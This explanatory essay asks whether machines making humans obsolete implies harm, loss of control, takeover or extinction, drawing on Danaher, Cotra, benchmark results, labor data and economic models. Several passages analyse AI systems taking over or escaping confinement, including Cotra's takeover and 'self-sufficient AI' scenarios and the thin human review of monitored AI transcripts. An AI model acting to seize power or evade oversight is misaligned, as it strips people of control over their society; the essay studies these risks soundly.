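# Human obsolescence and the singularity: does it imply harm, loss of control or takeover?

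## What does it mean to say that machines will make humans obsolete?

Humans are obsolete for a purpose when they are no longer useful, or no longer used, for it, usually because something else serves it better. Automation has long made workers in particular trades obsolete. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have extended the idea to people in general, since many of them expect machines to surpass humans at nearly everything. Many also expect that humans will then be worse off, lose control of their affairs, or be taken over by machines.

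Writers use "obsolete" to mean different things. In *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2026), an excerpt from his book *Obsolete*, Garrison Lovely coins the term "Obsoleting Machine" for a machine that produces labor. In this sense, human work becomes obsolete. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) is about existential risk, roughly the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. A reader could expect Lovely's machine to be built and still think that humanity will survive in comfort.

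### The singularity

The argument that machines will overtake people in every area goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In Good's account, human inventors become obsolete whether or not the machine is docile, but whether people stay in charge depends on its docility.

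The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted Good's passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. The paper gave the idea its usual name, the singularity. In the abstract, Vinge predicts that the means to create superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years, then writes, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended," without explaining how the two predictions are connected.

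The singularity, in this sense, is a supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that they far surpass humans and the future becomes hard to predict. Vinge thought the name fair and noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had already used it, according to a paraphrase his colleague Stanislaw Ulam published in the 1950s. As Vinge read him, von Neumann had only ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge himself expected a break by analogy with evolution. Natural selection solves problems by trying solutions out on living things, while humans can run the trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran them faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and people. Good had thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine he described in the 20th century, but nobody did. Vinge said he would be surprised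 if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

The body of Vinge's paper is less definite than the abstract about what the end of the human era would involve. He expects real technological unemployment on the way to the singularity, with an ever smaller elite doing the productive work. He denies that a superhuman machine would be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He lists physical extinction as one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening. Two of his four routes to superhuman intelligence involve enhancing people, through closer links between brains and computers or biological improvement of the intellect, so the beings who end the human era might be altered humans. Vinge does argue that humans would lose control, but because nobody could safely confine a much faster mind, not because people had stopped being useful.

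Later writers mostly use the term superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom substituted for Good's. It means an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, including scientific creativity and social skill. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar and means an AI that can do any cognitive task a human can. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane complain that the literature often treats the two as interchangeable. A machine can replace a worker without reaching either level. It only has to be good enough and cheap enough for someone to find the switch profitable, as Ben Werdmuller (2026) remarks in *AI will be able to defeat you, personally, very soon*.

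### Danaher's definition

The philosopher John Danaher opened his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019) with the sentence "Human obsolescence is imminent" and went on to call this an opportunity for optimism. He later admitted, in the article *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, that he had never fully explained what he meant by "obsolescence". There he gives a deliberately neutral definition, in which calling people obsolete does not imply that anything bad has happened to them.

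Danaher defines obsolescence as the state of no longer being useful or used, which is always relative to some goal or standard. A thirty-year-old computer may still run its word processor as well as it ever did, but it is obsolete because it cannot connect to newer devices or run current software, and because newer models serve its owner's goals better. Humans become obsolete when their cognitive, emotional and physical capacities do not match the standards their society sets. The claim that humans are obsolete is therefore incomplete unless someone says what they are obsolete for.

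The mismatch can come about in three ways. A person's capacities can decline through age, illness or accident. The standards can change while the person stays the same, as in Danaher's example of a Catholic priest in a country where the Church is losing influence. Or rivals, whether people or machines, can improve. This last change displaced the human computers, whom scientific and military projects once employed to do arithmetic in their heads or on paper. Their skills had not declined, but digital computers got better at arithmetic, and employers came to expect a level of performance that no person could match. After that, nobody had an incentive to teach the skill to the next generation. Better rivals led to higher standards, which fits Danaher's remark that actual cases can combine the mechanisms.

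How much obsolescence harms someone depends, he says, on how fast the change comes, whether the person can retrain, and whether society can find another outlet for their abilities. These factors aren't part of the definition, so two human computers who lost the same job on the same day were equally obsolete, even if one moved into programming and the other found nothing.

Danaher also draws two distinctions, which combine to give four forms of obsolescence. Obsolescence is actual when a person's capacities fall short of the standard, and perceived when the person or others believe they do. It is narrow when it concerns one skill or a small range of activities, and general when it covers a broad range, conceivably all of them.

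| | Actual | Perceived |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Human computers after the arrival of digital ones | An older worker whom employers wrongly assume to be unable to do a particular job |
| General | People fall short in every activity that society has a use for | Old people who could still contribute, and whom everyone, themselves included, takes for a burden |

Narrow obsolescence, both actual and perceived, has happened many times in history. Danaher thinks perceived general obsolescence is quite possible, but he has doubts about actual general obsolescence because people keep finding new purposes.

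A single case can fit more than one category in the table. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Lovely's book, opens with a software engineer who dreads the question "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" The "it" is usually a problem that has stumped his team, and Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, produces an impressive solution within minutes. The engineer doesn't mind having the solution, but he does mind that his colleagues no longer treat him as an authority, and he feels fungible, or perhaps obsolete. His obsolescence looks actual but narrow, limited to solving those particular problems. His feeling is about his wider standing as an engineer, and the evidence that this is obsolete is thinner, since he still has the job.

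### Cotra's "obsolescence regime"

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the word differently. In what she calls an "obsolescence regime", anyone who does not rely on AI loses out to competitors who do. The summary in *AI-Generated Audio for Planned Obsolescence* describes the first post of her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as an attempt to think ahead to a future in which AI makes all the most important decisions.

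Competition drives the process. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes how some companies and armed forces might become faster by letting AI guide their decisions, leaving others to follow or fall behind. Keeping up with AI-run operations would then take still more AI, until nobody could remove it from markets and essential infrastructure without risking a collapse. This could happen without anyone wanting it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites an argument by MacInnes and colleagues that competition forces everyone to adopt whatever works, even where people end up worse off.

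Danaher's term describes what people are good for, while Cotra's describes a competitive situation in which people can still be very useful. Farming shows the difference, because farmers depend on machines but are nowhere near obsolete. In a 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that yields would probably drop by well over 90% if farmers gave up their machines, so a farmer who refuses machinery cannot compete. But if all the humans stopped working, output would drop by 100%, because the tractors would sit idle.

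Cotra uses the same test, the loss of output when humans leave a sector, to mark three thresholds. At "adequacy", the loss first falls below 100%, so machines can do some of the work without people, even if poorly. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow the work more than removing the people. At "supremacy", output rises when the people leave. Chess has reached supremacy if the aim is to win as many games as possible per dollar, since a human partner can only defer to the computer or make its play worse. People may become obsolete in Danaher's sense at any of these stages, one task at a time. An obsolescence regime could begin before supremacy, while human work still adds a good deal to output.

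Cotra's regime also raises the question of control more directly. A farmer relies on a tractor for pulling power but decides where to drive it, while a general in Cotra's regime relies on AI for the decision itself. People can rely on someone's judgment and still keep control, as patients do when they can refuse an operation. They lose control when they can no longer refuse, check or withdraw, and *Superintelligence Strategy* needs its claims about entanglement to argue that reliance leads to this. Showing that machines outperform people at most tasks establishes obsolescence in Danaher's sense, but establishing it in Cotra's sense requires further argument.

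### Five separate claims

Discussions of the subject tend to run together five claims about humans:

- Obsolescence: people are no longer useful, or no longer in use, for some goal.
- Harm: people are worse off than they would otherwise have been.
- Loss of control: people can no longer direct or correct the course of their society, or of the AI systems in it.
- Takeover: AI systems, or a few people who command them, seize decisive power against the will of everyone else.
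- Replacement: humans cease to exist and machines take their place.

Being obsolete at work does not in itself harm a person. Suppose a retired bookkeeper's old firm now does its accounts with software. She is obsolete at her former trade, but she has a good pension, a garden and a vote. She is unharmed, unless being unneeded is itself a harm, and she has kept as much control over her affairs and her government as her neighbors who work. The example is limited, because her pension depends on an economy in which other people still work. People can also be harmed without being obsolete. A forced laborer in a mine suffers great harm because someone has a use for his labor.

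Humans could also lose control completely while their work is still needed. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee imagines a society in which an AI model makes all the high-level decisions, while humans wear cameras and follow its exact instructions through earpieces. He doubts that people would put up with this, but he roughly guesses that such a society would need tens of millions of them for jobs like mining and climbing telephone poles.

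A takeover could also happen while people are still useful. In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says it is plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it securely while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. Human conquerors have often been in that position. People can lose control without a takeover too, as in the sequence that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes, where AI gains its power because nobody can manage without it.

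Strictly speaking, machines that replaced humanity would not make it obsolete, because, as Danaher notes, one must still exist to count as obsolescent. Cotra points out that a takeover might not end in extinction. Extinction could also happen without a takeover if people had fewer and fewer children. But machines could outlast humanity only if human labor were already obsolete for their own upkeep. AI systems that killed every human while they still needed people to run the power plants and chip factories would destroy themselves too. Cotra therefore watches for "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems and supporting industry that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. Self-sufficiency would make it possible for machines to outlast humanity, but would not determine whether they had any reason to end it.

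Some of the connections hold by definition. A successful takeover deprives nearly everyone of control, and people who no longer exist cannot control anything. But obsolescence does not by definition imply any of the other four. Forecasters can expect obsolescence and stay agnostic about the rest. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Cotra predicted that AI would probably beat the best human experts at every remote job in the early 2030s, and allowed that by then AIs might have taken over or humans might still be in control.

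Obsolescence implies a further claim only with an added premise, which has to be stated and tested. Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in an interview quoted by Werdmuller that "pretty much all humans on Earth will become unemployable". Lin added that AI will very soon be more capable than "you, personally", and able to defeat you. More capable AI would make people unemployable only if it were also cheap enough and employers chose it, which Werdmuller calls an entirely human decision. AI able to defeat people would actually do so only if it, or somebody in command of it, had a reason to act against them and they failed to prevent it. Evidence about the job market is relevant to the first inference but barely to the second.

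## Can people in general become obsolete, and how far has it gone?

People can become obsolete at particular jobs, as the human computers did. Lin and many other forecasters expect machines to displace people from nearly everything. Danaher doubts that this larger claim makes sense when taken to its limit. He writes in the abstract of his article that actual general obsolescence is not a coherent concept, but in the body he marks it "uncertain".

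### Danaher's case against complete obsolescence

Danaher argues that anyone who expects general obsolescence is assuming that humans serve a finite list of purposes and would have none left once machines had taken over all of them. He calls this a fallacy because people are adaptable and keep inventing new things to do, and he sees no obvious limit to the purposes they can serve.

Danaher then points out that people do some things for their own sake. Machines have long played better chess than humans, but human tournaments are still popular, and players still work hard to improve. An employer who pays for bookkeeping wants her accounts in order, so she can use whichever person or machine does it best. A chess player wants to play chess himself, which a computer cannot do for him, however well it plays. Danaher thinks friendships and family relationships are probably similar, since people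 do not value them mainly for what they produce.

Danaher defines obsolescence relative to a goal, so he can consistently say both that humans are, strictly speaking, obsolete at chess and that the idea of obsolescence "simply makes no sense" for games. Human players are obsolete if the goal is to find the strongest move, but not if it is to enjoy a hard game or watch two people play one. Cotra had a goal like the first in mind when she counted wins per dollar.

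The point about chess is stronger than the point about the list. Suppose people invented a new useful service every week, and a machine could learn each one faster than a person could. The machine would soon be the better choice for every service on the list, even if the list never ended. Displaced workers found new occupations in the past partly because the machines that displaced them could do only a narrow range of tasks. Digital computers took over arithmetic, for example, but could not then learn to do the new programming jobs. Danaher's appeal to human adaptability therefore works only if machines stay less adaptable than people, which anyone who expects artificial general intelligence denies.

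The point about chess holds however good machines become, but it shows only that people would still have things worth doing. It leaves open whether anyone else would need them to do anything. People might spend their days playing chess and seeing friends even if they could do nothing that anyone would pay for. Some of the things worth doing are also things others want people to do, since spectators pay to watch human players and a parishioner may want a human priest. Whether such demand could support many people is a question about wages.

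Danaher gives three reasons for leaving the matter open:

- Some individuals do lose nearly all their capacities, such as a person in a persistent vegetative state. He adds that such cases are rare and that technological change is not usually the cause.
- People may be able to find new purposes in principle and still fail to find them in practice. Present societies are attached to the work ethic, and their institutions change slowly. If machines displaced workers quickly, some people might become obsolete for all practical purposes. Marxists call people whom capitalist production does not need "surplus populations".
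- People can fall behind other people even in activities they pursue for their own sake. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who writes about technologies for enhancing humans, argues that someone who solves a sudoku does so in the shadow of those who solve it faster.

Of these, only the slowness of institutions has much to do with AI. Sparrow's faster solvers are enhanced humans, and Danaher thinks that losing rank to other people hurts more than losing it to a machine. Obsolescence caused by slow institutions would also depend on a particular social order, so a different order could undo it, though that would be little comfort to a person who lived through it.

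### Vallor on "superhuman" machines

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the comparison between humans and machines that underlies these forecasts. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) recalls questioning Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist who warns that humans could lose control to "superhuman" AI, at a conference in September 2023. She asked how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She argues that using "superhuman" this way reduces a human being to a performer of tasks. A machine can have superhuman speed or accuracy without being more than human. She agrees with Bengio that putting powerful and unreliable AI in critical infrastructure is dangerous, but she thinks he can make that argument without calling AI superhuman.

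Vallor's objection works against the claim that machines surpass humans in every way that matters, but it is much weaker against the economic claim that people will stop being useful as workers. A company wants its payroll to be correct and on time. Digital computers replaced human computers even though they had no empathy or self-reflection. Her point has economic force only where customers want the human qualities themselves, as a grieving person may want to talk to someone who has also lost a parent.

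Part of Vallor's essay is also out of date. She wrote in May 2024 that AI tools could answer the questions people chose to ask them and "paint us pretty pictures", and that the most ordinary human does vastly more than the most powerful AI system. That comparison is hard to defend in late 2026 if it is about tasks, but it does not depend on how many tasks machines can do if it is about what a person experiences and cares about.

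She also warns that talk of superhuman AI encourages people to devalue human agency. In Danaher's terms, such talk could spread perceived general obsolescence from old people to everyone else.

### What machines now do better

Mathematics provides some of the clearest evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of a model it released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra has also contributed to new mathematics. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered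 that number to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186.

Astra also did well on unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the levels. It scored 62.7% with the standard software setup, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with a setup that also preserved its earlier reasoning. A low score can therefore reflect the software as much as the model, and an employer might get much better results by changing the software. The employer would also care about price, and these two test runs cost $26,000 and $19,000.

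Astra scored much lower on several tests that look more like office work. OpenAI reports 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which it lists under computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which it lists under professional work. A model can therefore answer nearly every question on a very hard mathematics test and still fail more than half of a set of professional tasks. This gap may not last, since OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 18.1% on AutomationBench. OpenAI gives no human scores for comparison, so we can't conclude from these results that people are better at such work.

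In medicine, researchers have compared machines with practitioners directly. Microsoft's MAI-DxO organizes an AI model into a simulated panel of clinical experts. It works through a case in steps, deciding what to ask the patient, ordering tests based on the answers, and revising its hypotheses as the results come in. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that most medical AI instead takes in all of a patient's symptoms and results at once.

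Microsoft's researchers published a study of the system in *Science* in October 2026. They tested it on 304 complex cases that had appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and on a second group closer to what emergency departments usually see. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
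| Complex cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| Emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The complex cases exaggerate the system's advantage over actual hospital care, because the researchers tested generalists working alone, while a hospital can call in specialists for a baffling patient. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the system still scored 33 percentage points higher. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a separate study with a smaller gap, in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct emergency diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians.

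The cases in Microsoft's study were simulations, so the results do not show whether patients would recover more often. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but has not given a start date. So far, AI has beaten physicians at one important part of their work under test conditions.

### Whether people are still in use

People usually don't become obsolete just because a machine outperforms them. A physician who does worse than MAI-DxO in a simulation, for example, still has patients. Danaher describes the further steps using the example of driving. If autonomous vehicles prove safer, cheaper and more efficient than human drivers, employers will have a reason to switch. Laws and attitudes may then change too, until people view human driving much as they now view drunk driving. Cost, law or custom could keep people in a job for years after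 a machine begins to outperform them.

The companies that build AI have had the earliest access to it and unusually strong reasons to use it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One step below full autonomy, AI "leads", meaning that it does most of the work while people give high-level instructions and supervise.

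Anthropic estimates that in August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and no part that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's announcement, the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

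The estimate thus depends on Claude models' ratings of work done by Claude, at a company that sells Claude. It also describes how people and AI currently divide the work, which gives little evidence of what would happen if the people left, and that is what Cotra's thresholds measure. Without supervision, some of the work in which Claude leads might continue, and some might go badly wrong within a day.

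People still supervise AI's work, but supervision is becoming partly automatic too. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity for further checks each week, and that about 50 of these go to human reviewers.

Outside researchers have partly checked the larger picture. METR, the nonprofit where Cotra works, examined about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the speed-up to AI's own help. Readers cannot check most of the basis for this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment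 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses these redactions and adds that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Even if progress has sped up this much, the lab may need its researchers as much as ever, since it has a reason to keep them if each achieves more with AI's help.

Programming shows how people can stop doing one part of a job and still be needed for the rest. Anthropic said in a securities filing that Claude made over 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. An earlier report, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, identifies human review as the new bottleneck.

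AI is also getting better at choosing the next step in research, which is much of what the remaining human researchers do. The Next Web describes an internal Anthropic experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026.

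### Why better machines have not displaced more people

Outside the AI companies, much of the extra work has not turned into finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30% (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Downloads did not keep pace either. This is probably because writing code was only one of the things holding releases back. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade customers to want it. When one step becomes much faster, the slower steps limit total output, and the people who do them may become more valuable for a while.

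AI's unreliability is another reason people are still needed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

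The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, so models probably make errors less often on ordinary questions. Still, an employer who wants to remove a person from a process cares more about consistency than about the best single attempt. If a system misreads one invoice in fifty and nobody knows which one, somebody has to check all fifty. A machine can therefore be faster and usually more accurate than a clerk and still need the clerk to check its work.

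### Employment in exposed occupations

Economists often estimate how "exposed" an occupation is, meaning how many of its tasks AI could do or help with. In its Economic Index report, which uses data from November 2025, Anthropic also factors in how often Claude succeeds at each task and how important the task is to the job. By this measure, Claude can do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. Its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Just over half of conversations on Anthropic's consumer service were collaborative, while businesses that built Claude into their own software mostly used it to automate tasks.

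An exposed worker may lose her job, or she may do more of it in less time and become more attractive to hire. Payroll records are more direct evidence of what has happened to employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022, after allowing for shocks to particular firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Budget Lab at Yale, 2025) looked at the American labor market as a whole and found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after the release of ChatGPT.

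Both findings can be true, since young workers in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. If AI caused the fall, employers may be keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners. The human computers' trade ended in a similar way, when nobody had a reason to train the next generation. But both studies use data from 2025 or earlier, when Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research, so they may understate what has happened since.

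### How far obsolescence has gone

Actual narrow obsolescence already exists, and AI has extended it to skilled intellectual work. At Anthropic, for example, AI now writes code well enough that people have largely stopped writing it by hand. Physicians did badly in Microsoft's simulation, but diagnosis by physicians is not yet obsolete, because patients and hospitals still use them. Perceived narrow obsolescence also exists, and the older workers Danaher discusses suffered from it long before AI.

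Perceived general obsolescence is plausible and could arrive early, because it only requires people to believe that they have nothing left to offer. Someone who reads that a model gets nearly perfect scores in mathematics may come to believe this about herself without seeing how well it does office work.

Broad economic obsolescence, in which hardly anyone is useful for work that others would pay for, is also plausible. Neither Danaher's argument nor Vallor's rules it out. It has not happened, and the evidence from mathematics, software and simulated clinics is weak evidence about jobs like nursing or roofing. For that to happen, machines would have to become reliable enough to work unchecked, capable of physical work, and cheap enough to be worth using. The present limits on computer work may not be permanent, since the score on AutomationBench rose from 18.1% to 41.4% between one OpenAI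 model and the next.

It is doubtful that people could become obsolete for every purpose. A machine might beat everyone at chess, write better letters to their friends and give their children better advice. But people who wanted to play, write or be parents themselves would still have a reason to do so.

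## If nobody needs human work, can people still make a living?

Most working people live mainly on what they earn from their work. If machines did nearly all paid work better and more cheaply, these people would lose their main source of income. This is the usual reason for thinking obsolescence would make them poor. Economists who discuss this danger often compare workers to horses.

### The horse analogy

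The comparison between workers and horses comes from Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics. His article *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), based on his testimony to Congress, used the replacement of horses by tractors as an illustration. In 1983 he predicted that human workers would become less and less important to production, just as horses had until nobody needed them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote this prediction in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) and take it seriously, though they think Leontief missed some important differences between people and horses.

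The United States had 26.5 million horses and mules in 1915 and 3.1 million in 1960, a drop of 88%, according to *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007). *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reported that inspected slaughterhouses killed only 6% of the horses and mules that left American farms in 1940. By 1956 they killed 49%, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food.

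Horses had stayed in use after many earlier machines were introduced. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a forum post, describes how railways cut the number of daily stagecoaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations. Trains could do only one of the horse's jobs, but motor vehicles and tractors eventually did nearly all of them, and new jobs for horses stopped appearing.

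In *What would "peak human" look like?* (2015), the economist Brad DeLong distrusts the usual reassurance that workers displaced by machines will find something else to do. He points out that the same argument would have applied to horses. Cheaper production left consumers with more money, and they could have spent some of it on things that horses made or moved. But an additional horse stopped being worth its feed and care.

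One reply is that people can learn new work. In *The Race Between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo say that humans, unlike horses, have an advantage in new and more complex tasks. This helps explain why past automation did not ruin workers, but the argument, like Danaher's appeal to human adaptability, holds only while people are better than machines at learning new tasks.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee rely more on what customers want. People go to plays, sports events and favorite bars partly for the company of other people, so some demand for human work would survive even if machines became very good. They admit that there might not be enough of this work for everyone. They add that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt, which would matter even if human work lost nearly all its value. A person without a job might have a pension, some shares or a government payment, while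 a horse had only what its owner chose to spend on it.

The horse analogy therefore works best as a warning about wages. It shows that a kind of labor can keep its value through centuries of technical change and then lose most of it within fifty years. It is a poor guide to what would happen to the workers, because their living standards would also depend on what they owned and what their governments did.

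### Comparative advantage

Some economists think human work could never lose its value completely, because of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if she gives up less of other goods to make it than her rivals would. She can have one even if her rivals are better at making every good.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives the example of a horse that can plow 1 acre or move 5 ton-miles of freight a day, and a tractor that can plow 5 acres or move 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs. But each acre the tractor plows means 10 fewer ton-miles of freight moved, compared with only 5 fewer for the horse, so the horse has a comparative advantage in plowing. A farmer with both should let the horse plow an acre and use the tractor to move an extra 10 ton-miles.

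This works only if the horse's upkeep is free. If the extra freight earns less than it costs to keep the horse, the farmer does better without it.

Suppose a machine can do a worker's day of work for $5, including electricity, repairs and whatever its owner could have earned by using it elsewhere. An employer who only wants the work done will not pay the worker more than $5. She might still find a job at $4 or $5, and both she and the employer would gain. But if food and shelter cost her $15 a day, she cannot live on the wage. Comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade, but they can be much smaller than the cost of staying alive.

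Both figures in this example could change. If machines were scarce and had many profitable uses, other buyers might bid up the price of a day's machine work to $40, and the most an employer would pay a person would rise to $40 too. Machines might also make food and housing cheaper, so that $5 was enough to live on. But farmers went on replacing horses even as the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. The post suggests that this was because stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's own time did not get cheaper as well.

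### What economists' models predict

Several economists have modeled what happens to wages when machines can do all work. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs for each. As computing improves, machines can do more of the tasks, starting with those that need the least computing power. The economy needs all the tasks, so workers can earn high wages as long as some important ones still require people.

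Automation pushes wages in both directions. It raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also crowds displaced workers into fewer tasks. New investment helps workers, because more machines doing the automated tasks make human labor relatively scarce. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
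|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, but never all of them | They rise roughly in step with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks very quickly, with a long tail of harder ones left | They collapse, then recover from about year 9 as investment catches up |

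When wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, they fall to a little over a third of their starting level, not to zero. Once machines can do every task, output is Y = A(K + L), where K is capital, L is labor and A is productivity. One more worker then adds A to output, the same as one more unit of capital, so the wage is A. With the numbers Korinek and Suh chose, the wage works out to about 1.4 at the start and 0.5 after the collapse. Meanwhile, the economy grows by 18% a year in the baseline AGI scenario.

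Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gets a more encouraging result for wages. He assumes that computing power (compute) can eventually do any kind of work and that its supply keeps growing. Each worker then earns at most the value of the compute needed to replace her. This is the $5 limit from the earlier example, but Restrepo also works out what the compute is worth. The limit does not fall to zero because compute has other valuable uses.

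Restrepo argues that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI. If a small group of workers set up a zone without AGI and produced everything the old way, they would produce as much as they used to earn. If this were more than their wages in the new economy, moving them into the zone would raise total output. But a competitive economy already uses workers where they add the most, so their wages in the new economy must be at least as high as before. This result applies to workers as a group, and some of them could still lose a great deal. People whose rare skills had earned them a premium would lose it as soon as machines had the same skills.

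Restrepo's conclusion about wages differs from the earlier paper's largely because the two make different assumptions about what workers need to produce things. People in Restrepo's pre-AGI economy need only their own labor, so they can go back to the old way of working. Korinek and Suh's workers use capital from the start. When machines can do everything, capital earns a higher return elsewhere, so people who wanted to work the old way would have to pay more for their equipment. Real workers also need equipment, as well as land and energy. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if such resources are limited, though he expects AGI to help expand their supply.

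Restrepo's model is much less encouraging about labor's share, the fraction of total income that goes to workers. As compute grows without limit and wages do not, that share falls toward zero. This could take a long time. He cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, which would make the computers equal to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The computer estimate dates from 2023, but even a much larger figure would leave the world's computers far short of eight billion brains.

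### Demand for human-made things

A model in which customers don't care who does the work may overstate how far labor's share of income would fall. The economist Philip Trammell explores this possibility in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026). Suppose people mildly enjoy live music by human performers. Machines eventually make ordinary goods so plentiful that people gain little from having more of them, while the supply of human performers hardly grows. People might then spend most of their income on concerts, and labor's share could rise toward 100%.

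Trammell thinks this is unlikely. Natural beaches and historical artifacts will stay scarce too, and people may prefer to spend their money on those. An evening at a human concert also takes time away from entertainment that machines may have made far better. He adds that wages could rise even as the share falls, although he does not rule out wages falling to zero.

In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht (2026) is more optimistic. When manufactured goods became cheaper, Americans did not spend all the savings on more goods, and services, which tend to use a lot of human labor, now make up about two-thirds of consumer spending. Albrecht expects richer people to keep buying care, teaching, live performance and the like. He calculates that even if AI took over 85% of the economy and labor accounted for only 30% of the value of the rest, labor's share of the whole economy would still be 4.5%.

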